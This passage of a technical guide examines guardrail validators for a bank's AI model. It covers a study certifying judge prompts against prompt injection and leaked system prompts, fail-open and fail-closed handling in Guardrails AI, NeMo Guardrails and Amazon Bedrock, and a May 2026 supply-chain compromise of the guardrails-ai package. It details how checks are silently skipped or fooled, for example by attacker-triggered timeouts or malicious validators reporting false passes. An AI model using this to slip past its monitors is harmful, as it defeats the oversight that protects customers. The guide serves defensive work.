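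Jawad and colleagues tested both versions on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a text, with limits of 10%, 20% and 30%. CPS found no acceptable prompt in four of 12 settings, while CRISP found one in all 12. Every selected prompt stayed within its limit on a third part of the data. With GPT-5.4 mini as the judge on one dataset, CRISP's prompt passed 78% of harmless texts at the 10% limit and 89% at the 30% limit. The researchers also repeated the CRISP test on 50 random divisions of a dataset at each of two limits. CRISP found a prompt in 99 of the 100 runs, and all 99 prompts stayed within the limit.

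For model outputs, they tested only a 30% limit on the share of violations missed. The prompts that CPS selected missed 21% of leaked system prompts and 15% of privacy violations, while passing 78% and 97% of harmless replies, respectively. A certificate at this level would allow up to 30% of leaks through, which a bank would be unlikely to accept if it had no other check.

The certificate depends on several assumptions:

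- The labeled attacks are a random sample of those the judge will face. If the mix of attacks or customers changes, the certificate no longer applies.
- Each example is independent of the others. A thousand small variations on one attack provide much less evidence than a thousand different attacks.
- The labels are correct, since the method counts misses against them.
- The judge stays the same and always gives the same verdict on the same text.
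- Attackers do not adapt to the judge or keep trying until something gets through.

Jawad and colleagues tested the effect of repeated attempts separately, with 30 attacks and up to 100 variations of each. A prompt from an ordinary optimizer eventually let through 80% of the attacks. CRISP's prompt with the 10% limit let through no more than 7%, but the certificate doesn't guarantee this result.

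A stricter limit also requires more labeled examples. To certify a single prompt at a 10% limit, with the same 10% chance of error, the bank would need at least 22 bad examples with no misses. A 1% limit would require 230, and choosing among 20 prompts would raise this to 528. If one reply in 1,000 is bad, the bank would have to search about 528,000 replies to collect 528 real bad ones.

The bank could apply the same calculation to a whole chain by counting a miss only when every validator passes a bad reply. This would account for correlated errors because it uses the chain's actual misses. Limiting how many good replies the chain rejects would need a separate calculation on good replies.

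## When a check does not run or cannot be trusted

The error rates of a validator describe only the replies that it actually checks. In production, each check on a reply has one of three outcomes:

- **Passed**: the validator ran and found no fault.
- **Failed**: the validator ran and found a fault.
- **Not checked**: the validator reached no verdict, for example because a remote service timed out, a judge's answer was unreadable or the application left out the tariff sheet.

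Guardrails AI has result types for a check that passes (PassResult) and one that fails (FailResult), but none for a check that never finished. The developer therefore has to decide whether to release an unchecked reply (failing open) or withhold it (failing closed).

### Recording "not checked" as "passed"

Suppose the bank sends each reply to a remote judge, which compares it with the tariff sheet. A programmer who doesn't want a slow judge to hold up customers might write this:

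```python
try:
    supported = judge_supports(reply, tariff_sheet)
except TimeoutError:
    supported = True
```

Failing open may be a reasonable choice here. The mistake is setting `supported` to true both for replies the judge approved and for replies it never assessed, so nobody can tell them apart later. A validator that flags 2,088 of 100,000 replies a month raises about 70 alarms a day. If its service went down for a day, the bank's dashboard would show no alarms, which could look like an improvement in the model.

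Recording the timeout as a failure causes other problems. If the failure action is reask, the model would have to rewrite a reply that may have been correct. With noop, the reply would go out anyway. The outage would also inflate the validator's false positive rate.

A custom validator can keep the third outcome separate:

```python
except TimeoutError:
    if self.fail_open:
        return PassResult(metadata={"checked": False})
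    raise
```

If the validator fails open, the guard's history contains a pass with a note that no check ran, and the bank can count these notes. If it fails closed, the application receives the timeout as an error. The bank's earlier code catches only ValidationError, so it needs another branch that sends a standard answer when a check times out.

### Five remote validators

Suppose the bank uses five remote validators, each available 99.5% of the time, and their outages are independent. The chance that all five are available for a given reply is 0.995⁵, or 97.5%, so about 2.5% of replies miss at least one check. The table shows what happens to replies that pass every check that does run:

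| Policy | Withheld because of an outage | Released with a check missing |
|---|---|---|
| All five fail closed | 2.5% | 0% |
| Two fail closed, three fail open | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| All five fail open | 0% | 2.5% |

At 100,000 replies a month, 2.5% is about 2,500 replies. If all five validators depended on one cloud provider and always went down together, only 0.5% of replies would be affected, but those replies would miss every check.

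Retrying helps with brief faults. If each retry had an independent 99.5% chance of success, one retry per validator would reduce the affected replies from about 2,500 to about 12. Retrying would do little during a long outage, and 0.5% downtime could mean a single 3.6-hour outage in a 30-day month.

Whether a validator should fail open or closed depends on the fault it looks for. The validator in the base-rate example has 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate, and one reply in 1,000 is bad. In a month, it is unavailable for about 500 replies. If it fails open, the bank releases an average of 0.45 bad replies that the validator would have caught. If it fails closed, the bank withholds about 490 good replies that the validator would have passed. Failing closed is therefore worthwhile if a bad reply does more than about 1,100 times as much harm as a withheld good one. With the costs from the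 earlier threshold example, failing closed is worthwhile for leaked account numbers, at £2,000 each, but not for mentions of Northbank, at £50 each.

This calculation assumes that bad replies are no more common during outages. An attacker might be able to cause a timeout, for instance by getting the assistant to write a very long reply. A validator that guards against attacks should therefore usually fail closed, even if accidental outages are rare.

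### Unreadable verdicts in NeMo Guardrails

A check may not work even when every service is available. In NeMo Guardrails, a content-safety rail sends text to a guard model, then looks for a verdict in the model's answer. Before version 0.24.0, the software could treat an answer it could not parse as a successful check. NVIDIA says the software now reports the parsing error.

Such errors are a particular risk when a team changes its guard model, because the new model may format its verdict differently. NVIDIA's next release, 0.24.1, added parsing for answers from Nemotron 3.5, one of its own models.

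Version 0.24.0 also fixed a bug in the NeMo Guardrails server, which can run rails on existing messages without generating a reply. Previously, if the bank requested output rails but sent only Maria Lopez's question, the server could return a pass even though there was no reply to check. It now returns HTTP 422, a status code for a request that a server can read but cannot carry out.

The optional IORails engine now distinguishes a policy block from a rail that broke down. If a rail breaks down during streaming, the engine fails closed. Developers can choose whether errors from F5 AI Guardrails, an outside scanning service, fail open or closed.

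A bank that upgrades may see more errors even though its checks are no less reliable, because the older version may have counted some of the same problems as passes.

### Missing tags in Amazon Bedrock

In Amazon Bedrock, an application can leave out a check by formatting its request incorrectly. Automated Reasoning checks, Bedrock's formal-logic checks, have different requirements in each of its programming interfaces:

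| Interface | What the application must do | Result if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| ApplyGuardrail | Submit the reply to be checked; tags are optional | An error |
| Converse | Put some of the input in a `guardContent` block | No check and no error |
| InvokeModel | Wrap the input in XML tags and declare their suffix | No check and no error |

With Converse and InvokeModel, Bedrock adds the model's reply to the check automatically, so the developer only needs to tag the customer's question. A developer could easily overlook this tagging, since the reply is the text that needs checking. Bedrock's word, topic and sensitive-information filters still run without the tags, so a developer who tested the guardrail with a forbidden word would see it work and might wrongly assume that the logic check was working too.

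If the field `automatedReasoningPolicyUnits` is 0, the check was skipped. AWS recommends confirming that it is above 0. The bank's code should do this for every reply, because a later change to the request could remove the tags.

A check may run but cover only part of the reply. The service translates sentences into logical claims, and a "valid" result applies only to the claims it could translate. Suppose the bank's policy contains the Gold fee but nothing about other banks. The service might return "valid" for "The Gold account costs £6 a month, cheaper than Northbank's" and list the comparison among the untranslated claims. An application that reads only the "valid" result would release a comparison that the service had not checked.

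Automated Reasoning checks never block a reply themselves, so the application also decides what to do when a check does not finish. If a reply is too complex to analyze, AWS suggests simplifying the input or sending a fallback message. If nothing in the reply relates to the policy, AWS suggests serving it without this check or using another kind of filter.

AWS's sample code for combining several findings returns the worst one, but it ranks "no translations" as better than "valid", so a reply with one of each counts as valid overall. If the list of findings is empty, the function returns Python's None, and code that blocks only "invalid" would release the reply.

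The bank can look for silent skips by comparing the number of replies sent with the number of checks completed. If its website sends 3,300 replies in a day and the grounding judge completes only 3,100 checks, at least 200 replies went out unchecked. The bank can also send a known bad reply, such as the one with the £4 fee, through the live chain every few minutes and alert staff if it passes. The test reply should take the same route as real ones, because a separate test script may include the tags that the website leaves out.

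### When a supplier closes a service

A remote validator can also become permanently unavailable. Guardrails AI used to distribute validators through a private registry, and some of these validators could run their models on the company's servers. *Remote Validation Inference* describes this hosted service as a free preview. With version 0.11.0, Guardrails AI began to retire both the registry and the servers, and set August 6, 2026 as the final cutoff.

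According to Guardrails AI, deployments had to make these changes:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Install Detect PII | `guardrails hub install hub://guardrails/detect_pii` | `pip install guardrails-ai-detect-pii` |
| Import it | `from guardrails.hub import DetectPII` | `from guardrails_ai.detect_pii import DetectPII` |
| API key for installation | Required | Not required |
| Run its model | Locally or, for some validators, on Guardrails AI's servers | Locally with `use_local=True`, or on the developer's own server with `validation_endpoint` |

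The validators kept their registered names, so developers didn't have to rewrite their guards. The old commands and imports also kept working for a time, so a team could install version 0.11.0, see all its tests pass and still depend on servers that were about to close.

The move to public packages has happened. PyPI, the public index from which most Python developers install software, lists 76 projects for Guardrails AI, including Detect PII, Competitor Check and most of the other validators on the Hub. It is harder to confirm that the servers have closed. *Remote Validation Inference* still describes them as "being shut down on August 6, 2026", which confirms only that the closure was planned. AI Engineer, which publishes profiles of AI organizations, gives August 25 as the cutoff for installing from the Hub. Both dates have passed, so the bank should not rely on either the registry or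 the servers.

If the bank's code recorded connection errors as passes, every reply after a closure would have gone out without the check, and nobody would have noticed. If it treated them as failures, the bank would have noticed at once, but customers would have received standard answers until somebody fixed the problem.

Running the models locally avoids dependence on the supplier's servers and keeps customers' text inside the bank, but it can be slow. Guardrails AI warns that some validators' models take tens of seconds on an ordinary processor and milliseconds on a GPU, so a bank that only changed the setting might replace an unavailable check with one that times out. Using its own GPU server would make the checks faster, but the bank would then have to keep the service running itself.

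The legal technology company Harvey bought Guardrails AI in a deal that Harvey's law firm, Latham & Watkins (2026), announced on September 10, 2026. According to Harvey (2026), the founders and their team are joining its product and engineering organization. The library is open source, so the bank can keep using the code it has. But the maintainers may now have less time for validators that Harvey doesn't need, so the bank should have someone who can repair the ones it depends on.

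### The compromised release of May 2026

On May 11, 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of the guardrails-ai package, numbered 0.10.1, on PyPI. The maintainers' advisory appears in a database of open-source vulnerabilities as OSV's *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (2026), with a severity of 9.6 out of 10. The US government's vulnerability database has its own record, NVD's *CVE-2026-45758 Detail*. Together with an early warning, OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026), they give this timeline:

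| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| May 11, about 6 p.m. | The attacker publishes version 0.10.1 |
| Within about two hours | Security researchers identify the malicious version, and PyPI quarantines the project |
| May 11, 10:49 p.m. | OSV publishes its early warning |
| May 13, 2 p.m. | Deadline for users to replace their Guardrails Hub keys before Guardrails AI invalidates them |
| June 5 | NVD publishes its record, which lists version 0.10.2 as a clean release |

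The incident affected anyone who installed version 0.10.1 from PyPI on May 11. These records contain no official count of installations. Harvey puts the library's downloads at more than 250,000 a month, an average of about 700 every two hours, but many of those would have been of older versions.

According to Gurucul's *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package*, the maintainers traced the attack to an employee's stolen GitHub access token, which let the attacker get the secrets needed to publish a release. The malicious package therefore had the right name and came through the project's own account. According to OSV's early warning, the attack was part of a wider campaign of credential theft.

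The advisory told users to return to version 0.10.0. No newer clean version existed at the time, but users could later upgrade to 0.10.2. The advisory also told anyone who had installed 0.10.1 to treat the machine as potentially compromised, replace every credential accessible from it and check their GitHub accounts for unauthorized changes. Removing the package was not enough, because an attacker could keep using stolen credentials.

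Guardrails AI found no requests to its servers from the malicious version and no evidence that anyone had taken user data through its systems. These findings do not cover the users' own machines, where the malicious version ran.

The quarantine caused a smaller problem because it applied to the whole project, including the clean version 0.10.0. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) explains that administrators can mark a project as potentially harmful so that users cannot easily install it. The maintainers therefore directed users to GitHub for the clean version. If the bank's servers downloaded the library from PyPI whenever they started, a new server could not have started normally during the quarantine. A private copy of each approved package would have prevented this.

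### What a validator can reach

A validator is a security measure, but it can also read much of the data the bank wants to protect. Detect PII receives the text before masking any of it. If the bank puts a list of Maria Lopez's balances in the metadata for one check, every other validator on that guard can read the list too.

Validators also run inside the application. Safety, a company that tracks vulnerable software, notes that the compromised package could act with the privileges of the process that installed or imported it. On the bank's server, that process may hold the key for the language model and the password for the customer database. Malicious code could use that password to run its own query, bypassing the one that limits Maria Lopez to her own account.

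A malicious validator could also change what customers read, for example by replacing the bank's phone number with a fraudster's while still reporting a pass. The bank can reduce this risk by comparing the final text with the original and investigating any change that a reported failure doesn't explain.

Installing a validator can also be risky. NVD's *CVE-2026-31233 Detail* describes a flaw in Guardrails AI up to version 0.6.7, in which the Hub's installer ran a script specified in the validator's untrusted package information. The move to PyPI retires that installer, but a validator from PyPI still runs its publisher's code as soon as the application uses it. The bank should therefore review even a simple validator such as Two Words as carefully as any other software, because a validator's access doesn't depend on how simple its task is.

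An application that accepted the latest version could have installed 0.10.1 if the bank had rebuilt it that evening in May. Specifying version 0.10.0 exactly would have prevented this, as would waiting a week before adopting any new release, because researchers found the problem within hours. The bank would need to exempt urgent security fixes from the waiting period to avoid delaying them.

The bank can also limit the damage from a malicious package that gets through by running the whole guard on a separate server that has no database password, cannot connect to unapproved addresses and receives only the text and metadata that the checks need. Moving only a validator's model to another server is not enough, because the validator's code would still run inside the application. A separate guard server can go down, so the application needs a rule for handling replies when it cannot reach the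 guard.
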